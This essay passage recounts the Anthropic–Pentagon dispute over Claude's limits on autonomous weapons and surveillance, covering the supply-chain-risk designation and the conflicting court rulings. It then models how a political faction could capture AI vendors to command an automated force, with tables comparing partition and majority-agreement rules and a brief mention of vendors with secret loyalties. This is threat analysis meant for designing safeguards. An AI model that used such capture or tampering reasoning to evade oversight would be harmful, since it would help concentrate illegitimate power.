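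In autumn 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, instructing the department to include "any lawful use" language.

A clause like that removes the vendor as a second principal. The law still binds the government, but the executive is the first to decide what the law permits, and a court may take months to correct a wrong decision.

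Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI had made things possible in surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful request might collect more about Americans than the user intended. More reliable models would resolve only the first objection.

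Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

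Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

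Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If that is right, the punishment could cost the company at least ten times the value of its Pentagon contract, and other vendors could make the same calculation.

### Two rulings on retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and that nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties came a day after Amodei's statement, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for raising its risk level. She concluded that officials wanted to make a "public example"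 of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see.

During oral argument, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit majority found no retaliation in a designation made on the same day under another law. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

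| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| May the department stop buying Claude? | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for counterbalancing. Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment but leaves the department free to buy only from firms that accept its terms.

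Anthropic argues in its pending petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Foretek reported the government's reply that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

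According to Freedom Bunker, Michael also said in his November CNBC interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is broader than the two limits in the court record. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the pro-administration outlet RedState, reports that the company had permitted weapons development.

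### Who should set the limits

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The appeals court majority wrote that "in our Republic" it is the president and the secretary of war who must balance the risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He writes that a company may decline the government's business, but a vendor that the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

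Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander would want to do that during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the limits themselves.

The department's distrust also grew because an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

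Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only the right not to sell for two purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, filings supporting the company on the D.C. docket include briefs from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former national security officials and 149 former judges. Some criticism of the government also came from the right. Calvert's *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) objects to "flimsy" security allegations against businesses, and the libertarian Cato Institute called the Pentagon's demand reckless.

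The government's argument is a good reason to change suppliers but a much weaker reason to forbid other companies to deal with Anthropic, because a firm that no longer sells to the military has no veto over it. This distinction should matter to a state worried about coups, since a vendor that can refuse the government and stay in business may refuse again when a president asks for something worse.

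It is unclear how much the punishment influenced other firms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. But Hegseth had said before the punishment that other vendors never raised Anthropic's objections, so some would probably have signed anyway. OpenAI's own limit on autonomous weapons also suggests either that the department accepted some limits from a company it had not quarrelled with, or that those limits add little to the law. Amodei, who was not neutral, took the second view in an internal memo that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

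### Investors and the White House accord

Reflection AI, one of the eight, has a financial tie to the president's family. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that its $2 billion funding round included 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. He therefore stands to gain if Reflection does well. The Pentagon approved the company for classified networks before it had released a model. These facts do not show that the investment affected the Pentagon's choice, nor do they show that 1789 controls the company, since it was one of many investors. A board seat or a right to block decisions would be stronger evidence of control. Reflection plans to publish its models' weights, which would make it harder for anyone to alter a copy that the state already holds.

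On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump at the White House. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

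The accord shows that a president can get most of the leading American developers to sign the same text on the same day, including one his administration was fighting in court. It does not show that he controls any of them, and a safety campaigner might want the same promises. The main concern is the overseer, because if that person could choose the auditors or see their findings first, one office would learn the weaknesses of every major supplier.

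### Party control in China

China's Communist Party already has several ways to influence technology firms. It can set up cells inside private companies, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. The state can also gain influence by buying very small stakes. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed company had taken 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director.

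Beijing has also made an example of a firm. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group two days before it was due. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech the month before, and he then disappeared from public view for nearly three months. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba, his other company, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Many economists shared the regulators' concerns about competition, so the speech may not have been the only cause.

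Chinese AI companies compete hard, and three of them appeared among the strongest open-weight developers in September. A leader in Beijing who divided his automated forces among the three would gain some protection against an insider at one company. The public would gain almost no protection against the leader, because the companies and the army all answer to the same party. The three companies would count as three independent developers against an insider, but as about one against the leader.

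The American case differs mainly in what happened next. Anthropic sued ten days after Trump's order and won an injunction 17 days after that. When it went public on 19 November, CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion.

### What could resist capture

Courts move too slowly to stop an overnight coup, but capturing several companies probably takes months or years, which gives judges time to act. They are less likely to act in wartime. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in an active conflict. That comparison left out the harm to the state of losing an independent supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the government "only had to win once". A faction can also appoint judges, though the record here is mixed, since Trump nominated both judges in the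 majority but another Republican president nominated the dissenter.

Employees can resist too. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. A company that needs hundreds of engineers to train a model cannot ignore many resignations, but it could if its own AI systems did most of that work.

Competition between political parties gives companies a reason to stay independent. A firm that expects the opposition to win in two years will hesitate to become the current government's tool. This protection is weakest in the case that matters most, a coup, because the faction planning it does not expect to hand over power and may convince the companies that it won't.

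Vendors from allied countries are harder for a domestic faction to capture. The faction cannot appoint their directors or delay their mergers in their home countries, although it can still refuse to buy from them. However, the vendors' own governments might capture them.

### How many firms a faction needs

Suppose vendors supply equal shares of an automated force. Under a partition, a faction must capture enough vendors to outmatch whatever part of the remaining force resists, while under an agreement rule it needs only as many vendors as it takes to approve an order.

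| Vendors | Partition, a fifth of the rest resists | Partition, half resists | Partition, all resist | Majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Under a majority rule, the faction must therefore capture as many vendors as it would under a partition when everyone else resists, and the rule works even if nobody fights. If the faction holds the presidency and commands the whole force, nobody else can order the remaining machines to resist, so capturing one vendor is enough under a partition. Under the majority rule, the faction still needs a majority of vendors, provided the weapon locks hold.

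Capturing two firms is not necessarily twice as hard as capturing one. Suppose a faction has a 30% chance of winning over each of three vendors.

| How the firms respond | At least two give in | All three give in |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Once one gives in, each later one has a 60% chance of doing so | 37.8% | 10.8% |
| One measure, such as a uniform contract term, moves all or none | 30% | 30% |

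A rule that requires all three systems to agree loses most of its protection when one political measure can influence every firm, just as it does when the systems share a technical cause of failure.

These figures also assume that the faction cannot choose its vendors, but a government can replace a firm that refuses, as the Pentagon did with Claude. If five developers are capable of the work and the faction may pick which three hold a vote, it needs only two willing firms among the five. If each is willing with the same independent 30% chance, the odds of finding two are 47%, more than double the 21.6% for a fixed list. If all three must agree, the odds rise from 2.7% to 16.3%. Having more developers normally makes a state safer, but here it gives the faction more firms to choose from.

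A state could guard against the political capture of several vendors at once by writing the list of voting vendors into law. Removing a vendor would require the legislature's consent, and a vacant seat would count as a vote to refuse. The legislature would also have to approve any change to the limits in the vendors' contracts, so no one could change them all with a single memorandum. In a country with three independent commands, each command could choose its own vendors, so the president could not offer or withhold the parliamentary guard's contracts.

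Protecting vendors' seats would make it harder to remove a vendor with a secret loyalty. A court could suspend one vendor at a time on evidence of tampering, while orders still required approval from both of the others. Either of those two could block every order during the suspension.
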